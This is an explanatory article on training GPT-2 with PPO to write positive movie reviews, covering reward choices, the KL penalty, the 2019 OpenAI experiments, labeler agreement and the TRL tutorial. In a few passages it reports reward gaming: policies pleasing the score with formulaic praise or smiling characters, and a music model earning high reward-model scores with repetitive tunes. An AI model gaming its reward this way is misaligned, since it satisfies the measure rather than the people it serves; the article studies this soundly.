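# Training GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews: the standard toy task for reinforcement learning from human feedback

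## What is the sentiment task, and what does each part of it do?

The sentiment task is a small experiment that uses reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, to write positive movie reviews. GPT-2 continues the opening words of a review, a second model scores how positive the result is, and a training algorithm changes GPT-2's weights to make high-scoring continuations more likely. A penalty keeps GPT-2 close to its starting point so that it still writes recognizable English. Teachers use the task to introduce reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of methods companies use to turn raw language models into assistants, and researchers use it to test new training algorithms without much compute.

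Before reward training, GPT-2 continued the prompt "I love John's work" with "but I actually have to write language". The scoring model, a sentiment classifier, gave the text a score of −1.90. The algorithm gets only a dozen or so tokens (words or pieces of words) and one score from each attempt. It shifts GPT-2's weights slightly to make continuations with good scores more likely and those with poor scores less likely. After 100 updates, each computed from 256 scored texts, the model continued the same prompt with "and I hereby recommend this film", and the text scored 4.16. These figures come from *GPT2-IMDB-pos*, the description of one trained model on Hugging Face's site. Hugging Face maintains TRL, the open-source library in which the movie-review version of the task first appeared.

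The experiment never gives GPT-2 a correct answer. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, an early write-up of the experiment, says this differs from supervised learning because the training signal is a single number rather than an explicit label. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. The experiment also keeps a frozen copy of GPT-2 from before reward training began. This copy, called the reference model, serves only as a fixed point for measuring how far the policy has drifted.

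### GPT-2 and the movie reviews

Given some text, GPT-2 outputs the probability that each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary comes next. OpenAI trained it without human labels on WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, and all the mathematics below depends on this.

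Because the program draws at random, one prompt can have many continuations. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page shows the small model continuing "Hello, I'm a language model," once with "a language for thinking" and another time with "a compiler, a compiler library". Reinforcement learning needs this variety, because if the policy always wrote the same continuation, there would be no better continuation to favor over a worse one.

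Two sizes of GPT-2 matter here. The TRL tutorial uses the smallest, which has 124 million parameters in 12 layers. Older texts call it the 117M model because OpenAI initially miscounted. The better-known research papers use the version Hugging Face calls *GPT-2 Large*, which has 774 million parameters in 36 layers. Both are very small by 2026 standards, though people were still downloading the 124M version about ten million times a month in the middle of that year.

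The reviews come from the film site IMDb, collected in Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which has 25,000 "highly polar" reviews for training, another 25,000 for testing, and some unlabelled text. *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced the dataset as a benchmark for classifiers. The tutorial uses it in three ways. GPT-2 first trains on the reviews for one pass to learn their style, and the resulting model becomes both the starting policy and the reference model. The classifier learns from the reviews' positive and negative labels. The first few tokens of each review serve as the prompts.

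This overlap makes the task easier because, when training starts, the classifier is scoring text much like the text it learned from. The match is imperfect because the classifier learned from whole reviews with strong opinions and now scores fragments of about twenty tokens, many of which break off mid-sentence.

### What the classifier returns

Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, the original tutorial, uses a classifier built on BERT, a type of language model that reads text but doesn't generate it. For each text, the classifier outputs two numbers called logits, one for the negative class and one for the positive. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that depend only on the difference between the two logits. The positive logit minus the negative logit equals the log odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that the text is positive. The tutorial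 prints the logits for two test sentences, and the other columns follow from them.

| Text | Negative logit | Positive logit | Log odds | Probability positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "this movie was really bad!!" | 2.34 | −2.73 | −5.06 | 0.6% |
| "this movie was really good!!" | −2.29 | 2.56 | 4.85 | 99.2% |

Different versions of the task take their reward from different columns. The tutorial uses the positive logit, and a later version, described on Hugging Face's *ppo gpt2 imdb* page, uses the probability. The task descends from an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which used the log odds. In that experiment, GPT-2 continued passages from books, and a classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored the continuations. Log odds of s correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s), so 0 means 50%, +4 means 98.2%, and +8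 means 99.97%.

Whether the reward is measured in log odds or probability changes what the training encourages. In log odds, moving from +4 to +8 adds as much reward as moving from 0 (an even chance) to +4 (about 98%). But moving from +4 to +8 raises the probability by less than two percentage points, so a policy rewarded in probability has almost no reason to do it. Log odds keep rewarding more emphatic praise long after any reader would agree that the review is positive.

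The positive logit does not determine the probability by itself, because adding 1 to both logits raises the reward but leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged. For the two test sentences, the logits are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, so the log odds are about twice the positive logit. If the same holds for "I love John's work", its final score of 4.16 corresponds to a probability above 99.9%. Rewards from different versions of the task can be compared only after such a conversion, and even then only roughly.

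The classifier reads the prompt and the continuation together, so every score depends partly on words that the policy did not write. Because the classifier has only two classes, its score can't show whether a text is off topic or badly written. Another of the examples for the trained model begins "I'd never seen a". Before any reward training, GPT-2 continued this with "heavier, woodier example of Victorian" and the start of a word that is presumably "architecture". The text scored 3.30, higher than "this movie was really good!!".

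### Where the human feedback went

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback into three stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model further on good examples of the kind of text they want. Second, in reward modelling, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many prompts, people mark the better one, and developers train a second network, the learned reward model, on those choices. Third, in policy training, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score well on the learned reward model, with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned version.

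Reward modelling rests on an assumption about how choices relate to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the prompt $x$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, and an option whose reward is one unit higher has about a 73% chance. Training picks the reward function r that makes people's choices most probable. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward for a given prompt.

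The usual tutorial on the sentiment task has a counterpart to the first stage, GPT-2's extra pass over the reviews, and carries out the last stage in full. It skips reward modelling and uses a ready-made classifier instead of a learned reward model. Nobody compares two continuations, so the tutorial contains no human feedback. The nearest thing to it is the set of labels on the IMDb reviews, which describe texts that people had written by 2011, not GPT-2's output.

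Research papers often use the classifier to compare texts instead of using its score directly as the reward. Ziegler and colleagues ran one version with the classifier as direct reward. In another, they used it as a "mock labeler" that picked the best of four continuations, as a person would have done, and they trained a reward model on its picks. Rafailov and colleagues also used a classifier to label pairs of continuations. In these setups the classifier replaces only the human labelers, and training still relies on comparisons. Whether the classifier's score is a probability or log odds no longer matters much, since both put any two texts in the same order.

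In such experiments the classifier's score is the ground-truth reward, meaning that the researchers define it as the true goal. This assumption is artificial, but it is also the main attraction of the set-up, because anyone can score as many texts as they like and compare the learned reward model with the classifier it was meant to imitate. When people judge the texts instead, nobody can look up how well a policy has really done. Because the score is the goal by definition, a good result shows only how well a method optimises a given score, not whether that score was worth optimising.

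### The objective and its optimum

Whatever supplies the reward, policy training pursues the same objective. Write $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a continuation and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

the average reward of its own continuations minus a penalty. The KL divergence in the penalty is the average, over texts that the policy writes, of $\log\,(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. The number β is the KL coefficient, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

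KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. At 6 nats, a typical continuation is about 400 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, since $e^6$ is roughly 403. Selection alone can produce much of this divergence. If a policy wrote exactly like the reference model but kept only the most positive 1% of its continuations, its KL divergence would be log 100, or about 4.6 nats, even though the reference model could have written every text it produced.

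Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It preserves some randomness in the output. It also keeps the policy's text similar to the kind on which the reward is a valid measure, which matters because a classifier's scores mean little on text unlike any it has seen. In style tasks, the penalty is also part of the task's definition, because the reward covers only sentiment and the penalty is needed to keep the text coherent and on topic. This last reason applies fully to the movie reviews, where the classifier's score does not reward grammar and any grammar that remains after training comes from the reference model.

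The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula, and the derivation takes a few lines. Rafailov and colleagues set it out in full, and the result is older than their paper. Fix a prompt $x$ and write the objective as one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right].$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and because $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the fraction:

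$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \,\right].$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let $Z(x)$ be its sum over all continuations, and divide by it to define

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^{*}) - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is $\pi^{*}$. This is the reference model's probability for each continuation, multiplied by the exponential of reward over β and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

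When we compare two continuations of the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels, and the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between them by $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$, so only the difference in their rewards matters. If a cheerful prompt adds two points to the reward of every continuation, the optimal policy stays the same, so it isn't a problem that the classifier scores the prompt as well.

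Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the form of the reward. Log odds are about twice the positive logit, for example, so a coefficient of 0.1 on positive logits is roughly as strict as one of 0.2 on log odds. A probability reward stays between 0 and 1, so the likelihood of one continuation relative to another can grow by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Log odds and logits have no such limit, and a text that the reference model would almost never write can become common if its score is high enough. The discussion of degenerate outputs gives actual numbers.

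The formula for the optimal policy is known, but it can't be computed directly because it includes $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible continuation. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10^75 possible sixteen-token continuations. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum for small KL divergences by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$, but larger divergences required too many samples. Ordinary gradient training fails for another reason. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the score can't be differentiated through the sampled text to update the weights.

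The original task therefore uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed for simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Each round, the policy writes a batch of continuations, and each receives its classifier score minus β times the log ratio from the KL penalty. A value function, here an extra output attached to GPT-2, learns to predict the reward to expect from a given point in the text. The advantage is the difference between the actual reward and this prediction, and PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. PPO makes several passes over each batch, which reduces the number of samples needed but risks changing the policy too much, so it clips the update. With the usual setting of 0.2, once a token has become 20% more probable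 than it was when the policy wrote it, raising its probability further no longer improves the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint on the update. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an easily computed approximation to a hard limit on how far the policy may move in a single update. Clipping compares the policy with its own state at the start of each round, whereas the KL penalty always compares it with the frozen reference model. Many small updates can therefore still move the policy any distance from that model despite the clipping.

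## Where did the task come from?

OpenAI researchers could control the sentiment of generated text two years before they used reinforcement learning to do it. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte of text. The model summarized the preceding text in 4,096 numbers, one of which tracked sentiment almost by itself. A threshold on that number classified IMDb reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. When the researchers held the number at +1 or −1 during generation, the model wrote favorable or unfavorable reviews, respectively. The unfavorable ones sometimes contained praise, possibly because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

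OpenAI described the number as a "direct dial" in *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), but had found it by luck. Nobody had chosen sentiment in advance, and nothing guaranteed a similar number for vivid description or accurate summaries. Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on finding such a number, because anything a person or a program can score can serve as the reward. The 2017 work also had two findings that matter for what came next. The model became a good sentiment classifier with very few labels, and matched some earlier systems with about a dozen. It was also sensitive to the kind of text it had learned from, and Radford and colleagues warned that a model trained on novels could not be expected to capture the exact sentiment of a review.

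Alec Radford was also one of the eight researchers behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which Ziegler and colleagues posted on September 18, 2019. They combined GPT-2 with a method of learning a reward from human comparisons, from 2017 work by Paul Christiano and others on Atari games and simulated robots, and a KL penalty, from work by Natasha Jaques and others on music and dialogue. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this paper formally defined many of the field's standard terms, including reward models and KL distances.

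OpenAI was motivated partly by safety. In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), it argued that games and robots cannot capture the complexity of language, and that some proposed safety methods depend on language, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The researchers tried four tasks: continuing a text positively, continuing it descriptively, summarizing news articles, and summarizing Reddit posts. They also built a version of the positive-continuation task that used no human labelers, and the movie-review task developed from that version.

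### A reward the researchers could look up

The texts in this "mock" sentiment task came from BookCorpus, a collection of books whose most common genres are romance and fantasy. Ziegler and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on BookCorpus, just as the TRL version later trained it on movie reviews. The policy then received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which means dividing the model's logits by 0.7 before turning them into probabilities. This favors likely tokens, so a token that was twice as probable as another became about 2.7 times as probable. They applied the same adjustment to the reference model in the KL penalty.

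The reward was the log odds from a small six-layer classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative Amazon reviews. The classifier was trained only on product reviews but used to score fiction, the reverse of the mismatch Radford and colleagues had warned about. This does no harm in the mock task, because the classifier's score is the goal by definition, even if its scores for fiction are strange.

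When people supply the labels, a policy may perform poorly because the labels are noisy, because the reward model learned them badly, or because PPO failed to find texts that the reward model scores highly. With a known reward, the researchers could test the last two causes separately. They could also vary the number of labels freely, since a simulated labeler costs almost nothing. They wanted a reward with some of the complexity of human judgment, so they trained a neural network on real reviews instead of counting cheerful words.

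The simulated labeler picked the highest-scoring of four continuations, $y_0$ to $y_3$. Call the index of its choice $b$. The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new output that produced a single number, and it trained on these choices to maximize the average of

$$\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended from two options to four. Since choices cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, the researchers shifted and rescaled the reward model's output so that rewards for the reference model's continuations had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A learned reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the reference model's average.

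The first experiment measured how many choices the reward model needed. The researchers trained the 124M version of GPT-2 five times in each condition, aiming for a KL divergence of 8 nats from the reference model. They set a target because runs with the same KL coefficient sometimes ended up with quite different divergences, which made their rewards hard to compare. A controller raised the coefficient when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per update.

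With 20,000 to 60,000 queries to the simulated labeler, the policy scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's output. In direct training, PPO received an exact score for each of about two million continuations. Even 60,000 queries cover at most 240,000 continuations and reveal only which of each four was best, so the reward model recovered most of the useful information from far less feedback. Early in training, the policy sometimes improved faster with the learned reward than with the real one, an effect Christiano and colleagues had seen in 2017. The experiment's weakness is that the simulated labeler was always correct and consistent. Training with a labeler who sometimes picked the wrong text would presumably take more queries.

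The second experiment tested PPO itself. The formula for the optimal policy, together with a known reward, gives an estimate of the best average score possible at any KL divergence. PPO fell well short of this optimum after training on two million continuations, but much longer training largely closed the gap. The main experiments also used two million continuations, so the policies trained on human choices had probably not reached their optimum either.

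The comparison covers only fairly small divergences, because estimating the optimum at larger ones takes too many samples. PPO's rewards kept rising beyond that range, but nobody knew how far they were from the optimum. The highest reward a method reaches at each level of divergence is now called its reward-KL frontier. PPO's frontier in 2019 was visibly below the theoretical one, so a better algorithm could still earn more reward at the same divergence on this task.

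### The same continuations judged by people

For the version with human labels, Ziegler and colleagues used the 774M model and hired labelers through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The labelers read a BookCorpus excerpt with four continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one. Showing four at a time let them compare more continuations for each excerpt they read. An earlier version asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers often used the scale differently, and their standards drifted during training as the policy's writing changed.

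Labelers were instructed to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, as well as the mood that events implied. They were to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative even when its attitude was positive, a rule that backfired when a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Labelers also learned from about 50 examples that the researchers had judged, so the written instructions do not fully define the task.

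To make the texts easier to judge, the researchers chose excerpts that began and ended at a period. They showed labelers only continuations with a period between the 16th and 24th tokens and cut the text off at that period. During training, a continuation without such a period received a fixed reward of −1, one standard deviation below the reference model's average reward. The target KL divergence was 10 nats.

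The researchers then compared finished models on 1,024 new excerpts and decided each comparison by a majority vote of three labelers. The table shows how a model trained on 5,000 human choices did against four others.

| Compared with | Share of excerpts on which labelers preferred the 5,000-choice model |
|---|---|
| The model before reward training | 88% |
| A model trained on the Amazon review classifier | 77% |
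| A model trained on 20,000 human choices | 48% |
| A model trained on 5,000 choices collected while the policy was changing | 50% |

The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 86%, but its table of human evaluations lists 88% for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. OpenAI also reported 88% in its announcement.

Quadrupling the labels brought no improvement, and performance declined only with fewer than 5,000. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks needed so little data because language models already represent sentiment well, citing the 2017 work on Amazon reviews. Training with a simulated labeler that never erred took at least 20,000 choices, but that experiment measured success differently. Its policy had to match the exact average score that direct training achieved, whereas the human-trained policy only had to produce text that people preferred to its rivals'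 text. The models also differed in size.

With 1,024 excerpts, the sampling error from the choice of texts is only about one percentage point. Variation between training runs is a larger source of uncertainty. Another run with the same settings might have produced a better or worse policy, and the researchers had no estimate of how much runs vary. They also used labelers from the same company for training and evaluation, which they called "perilous". A high score shows that the policy learned what these labelers reward, which could include their quirks.

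This affects how to interpret the 77% result, the paper's only direct evidence on how well a classifier can replace human judges. The classifier was trained on product reviews, with no instruction to consider characters' moods and no rule against offensive text. The comparison can't separate the effect of the classifier's training data from the effect of the instructions.

The printed samples suggest that labelers may have disliked continuations that sounded like reviews. Given a scene in a hall with Ailia and Gunnar, the classifier-trained model continued with "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." After a passage about a local politician, it twice called something a great or lovable story, and once advised reading it again. The model trained on human choices instead made the characters happy, with twinkling eyes and friendly greetings.

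Seven of the nine printed continuations from the model trained on human labels contain a smile in some form, compared with two of nine from the classifier-trained model and none from the model before reward training. Nine continuations of three excerpts are too few to measure the difference reliably, but a smiling character is an easy way to satisfy someone who has been told to look for positive moods. The labelers' standard was closer than the classifier's to what most readers would call a happy continuation, but a model could still meet it with a formula.

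### How far people agreed on what was positive

After collecting the data, the researchers took 100 queries that five labelers had each answered, and two of the researchers answered every query as well. Two people picking at random from four continuations would agree 25% of the time. Two labelers agreed 38% of the time, a researcher and a labeler 44%, and two researchers 62%. The margins of error are 2 points for the first of these figures and 5 for the others. (The main text of the paper gives 38% for researchers and labelers, but the detailed table in the appendix assigns that figure to pairs of labelers.)

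Even the people who had written the instructions chose different texts more than a third of the time. All four continuations came from the same model, and often none was clearly the happiest. "Positive sentiment" ruled out some texts and favored others, but it did not put four similar sentences in a definite order. A classifier always ranks them because it gives each text a number, and in the mock task, even a tiny difference between two numbers counts as a real preference.

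A rough calculation suggests that the labelers judged positivity much as the researchers did, but less carefully. Suppose that each query has one right answer, and that a person either sees it or guesses at random. The researchers' 62% agreement with each other then implies that each of them saw the answer about 70% of the time, and their 44% agreement with labelers implies that a labeler saw it about 36% of the time. Two such labelers should agree on about 35% of queries, close to the measured 38%. Errors from carelessness tend to cancel out over thousands of choices, which would explain how a reward model could learn from the labelers' choices.

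The same calculation fails for the summaries of Reddit posts. It predicts that labelers would agree with one another about 30% of the time, but they agreed 46% of the time, more often than they agreed with the researchers (38%). The labelers seem to have shared a standard that the researchers did not hold, which fits the paper's finding that labelers favored summaries copied from the source. More labels cannot correct a shared bias. On this evidence, sentiment was the safer task because the labelers' mistakes on it were mostly random.

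OpenAI soon changed its approach to labeling. For its next paper on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), led by Nisan Stiennon of the 2019 team, it kept in closer contact with labelers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents this as an attempt to reduce such disagreement. The 2020 paper reports that labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Those figures are for choices between two summaries, where guessing gives 50%, so the gap between them and the 2019 figures is smaller than it looks. Still, labelers now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another, which had not been true for sentiment.

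### The released code

OpenAI published its code with the paper as *lm-human-preferences* (2019), under a license that lets anyone reuse it. The release contains programs for training a reward model on human choices and for fine-tuning GPT-2 with it, along with trained models and some of the labels. The public version works only with the 124M model, although the labels are for text from the 774M model. It also supports only the simpler setup, in which labelers judge the reference model's output before reward training begins, and it includes no tool for collecting new labels. These limits mattered little for the style tasks, where collecting labels during training had brought no advantage. With the released labels, anyone with the right hardware could repeat the procedure without paying labelers.

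The code was designed for eight data-center GPUs and carried assumptions from its original task. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes how the writer Gwern Branwen adapted it to poetry and to folk tunes in a plain-text notation between November 2019 and January 2020. Branwen wrote a rating program and reduced the batch sizes to fit two consumer GPUs. The music runs failed at first because the notation rarely uses periods, so the rule for incomplete sentences gave every tune a reward of −1 and the policy had nothing to learn from. This took some time to discover. After Branwen removed the rule and collected about 7,400 ratings, the tuned model still won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons with the untuned one. Branwen suspected that there were too few ratings, and also found that the policy could easily get high scores from the reward model with repetitive tunes. The method's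 success with 5,000 labels on sentiment evidently did not extend to every kind of text.

The code later allowed a more exact check of the original results. In Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rewrote the code in PyTorch, a newer programming framework, and obtained nearly identical learning curves for sentiment and descriptiveness. Part of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted by then, so they substituted similar datasets. The old program ran on only one of the types of machine they could rent.

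Their hardest problem was with Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into weight changes. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant, and PyTorch adds that constant at a different point in the calculation than OpenAI's older framework did. With the constant set to the same value, the first PyTorch updates changed the policy about six times as much, measured by approximate KL divergence, and PPO's clipping took effect 4.4 times as often. The difference mattered little for the smallest GPT-2 but caused spikes in KL divergence in a larger one. They could have found it only on a task with published code and known learning curves, because the policy's reward rises either way.

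Von Werra had already given the task its better-known form in 2020, when his TRL library replaced the book excerpts with the openings of IMDb reviews and the Amazon classifier with one trained on the same movie reviews. The early project page, *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)* on GitHub, says that its version of PPO "largely follows the structure" of the 2019 paper, and lists positive movie reviews as its main example. Hugging Face's tutorial also takes most of its settings from Ziegler and colleagues. It uses the same unusual learning rate, 0.0000141, makes four passes over each batch, and adjusts the KL coefficient toward a target, which is 6 nats, as in OpenAI's released code. But the tutorial runs on one GPU instead of eight and takes about two hours.

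## How is the experiment run, step by step?

Those two hours cover 79 rounds of writing, scoring and updating. Hugging Face published the tutorial as a notebook, a document that mixes explanation with code, so readers can see every setting and rerun every step.

### Models and prompts

The program downloads two ready-made models. The first, gpt2-imdb, is a GPT-2 already trained on IMDb reviews, and the program loads it twice, as the policy and as the reference model. The second, distilbert-imdb, is a smaller and faster relative of BERT that scores the generated reviews. For readers who would rather train the scoring model themselves, an early copy of the library on GitHub includes a separate notebook for training BERT on IMDb.

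The prompts come from the 25,000 training reviews. The program discards reviews of 200 characters or fewer and keeps only the first few tokens of each of the remaining 24,895. The accompanying text gives the minimum as 500 characters, probably a leftover from an earlier version. The settings list prompt lengths of 2 to 8 tokens and continuation lengths of 4 to 16, but the function that draws the lengths excludes the upper limit, so prompts have 2 to 7 tokens and continuations 4 to 15. An opening as short as "This movie" doesn't yet express an opinion, so the policy can usually make the review positive without contradicting anything.

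### One round of the loop

The policy continues 256 prompts, sampling each token from its full distribution. The classifier's logits for the positive class are the rewards, and PPO then makes four passes over the batch.

A round takes about 90 seconds. In the run that Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning* documents, the PPO step took most of that time, mainly because of the gradient calculations, and text generation came second. Rewards varied widely during the first ten rounds, and then a solid band of high rewards appeared.

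The run is set to 20,000 continuations, which rounds up to 79 batches of 256, or 20,224. There are more prompts than that, so the policy is trained on each prompt at most once. It therefore can't learn which continuation suits a particular prompt and has to learn a way of writing that works across all of them. OpenAI's 2019 runs used about a hundred times as many continuations.

After training, the program picks 16 reviews at random and has both the original and the trained model continue the opening of each. The mean reward rose from 0.16 to 1.69 and the median from −0.55 to 2.48. The sentence "this movie was really good!!" has a positive logit of 2.56, so nearly half of the new texts scored about as well or better. The mean stayed below the median because some continuations still scored badly. With only 16 prompts and one continuation per model for each, a few unlucky draws could change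 the mean considerably, so the check is better evidence that the reward rose than of how much it rose. About four-fifths of the reviews had also supplied prompts during training, though this matters little when a prompt is only a few common words.

The library also had a variant in which the user requests a sentiment. Hugging Face's *Sentiment Tuning Examples* lists it alongside the original as a notebook called gpt2-control. The reward must now depend on both the request and the text. The simplest choice is to use the positive logit when the user requests praise and its negative when the user requests criticism. A policy that praises every film succeeds at the original task but would fail every request for criticism, so the variant is a harder test of whether the policy still responds to its prompt.

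### One update in numbers

The classifier gives one score per text, but PPO needs a reward for each token, so the program has to compute these rewards from the score and the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues give a small example in their Hugging Face post about rebuilding OpenAI's 2019 code. The prompt is the single token "usually", and the three tokens of the continuation are a comma, "he" and "would".

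In the first round, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every penalty is zero. After some training, the policy might assign the probabilities in the table, and the continuation might receive a score of 0.4. The KL coefficient here is 0.2, the tutorial's starting value.

| Token | Log probability, reference model | Log probability, policy | Log ratio | KL term (−0.2 × log ratio) | Score | Token's reward |
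|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "," | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 | +0.0663 | | 0.0663 |
| "he" | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 | +0.0085 | | 0.0085 |
| "would" | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | +0.6351 | −0.1270 | 0.4 | 0.2730 |
| Whole continuation | −12.1883 | −11.9273 | +0.2610 | −0.0522 | 0.4 | 0.3478 |

Training raised the policy's probability of "would" from 2.1% to 3.9%, which incurs a penalty. The comma is less likely under the policy than under the reference model, which earns a small bonus. Over the whole continuation, the log ratio is 0.261, so the text is about 30% more probable than before training, and the penalty lowers the score by 0.05.

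The table correctly subtracts β times the log ratio from the score. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* defines the total reward as R = r − β·KL, and Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a 2026 version of the algorithm, also subtracts the KL term from the score. Huang and colleagues print the calculation with the opposite sign. A program that added the term would assign a reward of 0.527 to the word "would" and reward the policy for drifting away from the reference model.

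PPO next compares these rewards with the value function's predictions to compute an advantage for each token. The score arrives only at the last token, so the program works backwards from there to credit earlier tokens for what followed them. At each token it computes a prediction error, which is the token's reward plus the value predicted after it minus the value predicted before it. The token's advantage is this error plus 0.95 times the next token's advantage.

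Suppose the value function predicts 0 everywhere. The advantage of "would" is 0.273, that of "he" is 0.0085 + 0.95 × 0.273 = 0.268, and that of the comma is 0.0663 + 0.95 × 0.268 = 0.321. All three are positive, so PPO would make the whole continuation more likely. If the value function predicted 0.35 before every token, close to the actual total, the advantages would be about −0.08, −0.06 and 0.00, in the same order, and PPO would change the model very little.

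OpenAI's code then rescales the advantages across the batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so a continuation with a positive score can still become less likely if the rest of the batch did better. PPO applies the clip last. If the policy in the table wrote the continuation, it gave "would" a probability of 3.9%. Once the four passes have raised that by 20%, to about 4.7%, raising it further in this round doesn't improve PPO's objective.

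### How the KL coefficient adjusts itself

The coefficient of 0.2 is only a starting value. After each round, a controller like the one in OpenAI's 2019 runs adjusts β toward the target of 6 nats:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left(1 + \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{6} - 1,\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right)\cdot\frac{256}{10{,}000}\right).$$

The fraction on the right is the batch size divided by a setting called the horizon, which determines how quickly the controller reacts. At 6.6 nats, the divergence is 10% too high, and β rises by about a quarter of a percent. At 9 nats, it is 50% too high, but the clip caps this at 20%, so β rises by half a percent, from 0.2 to 0.201. The clip also caps shortfalls below the target at 20%. Since the policy starts out identical to the reference model, the divergence starts at zero, and the controller first reduces the penalty.

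The tutorial copies OpenAI's target, but its run is too short for the controller to change β much. Even if the controller moved β in the same direction for all 79 rounds, β would end at about 0.30 or 0.13. Doubling it would take 136 rounds. OpenAI's runs of two million continuations gave the same kind of controller enough time to reach almost any value, so their target determined the final divergence.

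Hugging Face concedes in a note under the results that the divergence has probably not reached its target by the end, and that getting there would take longer training or a higher initial coefficient. A higher coefficient lowers the divergence, so the run presumably finished above 6 nats. A policy can nearly always get a higher reward by drifting further, so the tutorial's mean reward of 1.69, at an unknown divergence, isn't a fair baseline for another method's reward at 6 nats.

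### When the KL estimate turns negative

A true KL divergence is never negative, but the program's estimate of it can be. An exact calculation would need the probability of every possible continuation, so the program estimates the divergence from the texts it has. In the usual procedure, described in RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the policy generates text, both models assign log probabilities to its tokens, and the program averages the differences. The difference for a single token is often negative, as it is for the comma in the worked example. Over many texts the positive differences outweigh the negative ones, but only if the program sampled the tokens from exactly the probabilities it uses in the formula.

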